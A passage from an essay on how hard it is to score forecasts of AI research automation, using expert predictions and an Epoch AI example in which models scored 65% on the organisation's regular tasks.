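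The parallel with AI research is loose. The cost of electricity is a single, checkable number, while "automation of AI R&D" covers many tasks and depends on what people still have to do. Experts can also underestimate progress on one part of the work and overestimate it on another. Owen's two most optimistic participants were right about agents, but that doesn't make them better forecasters in general, because when eight people hold three different outlooks, at least one is likely to look right afterwards.

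A more recent forecast shows that even a plain prediction can be hard to score. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI some of the tasks in Ho's own job. It failed all of them, and Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on a larger set of Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects. Ho's forecast seems likely to come true early, but the tasks were different, and a score of 65% doesn't show how many of them an employer could give to AI without checking the results.
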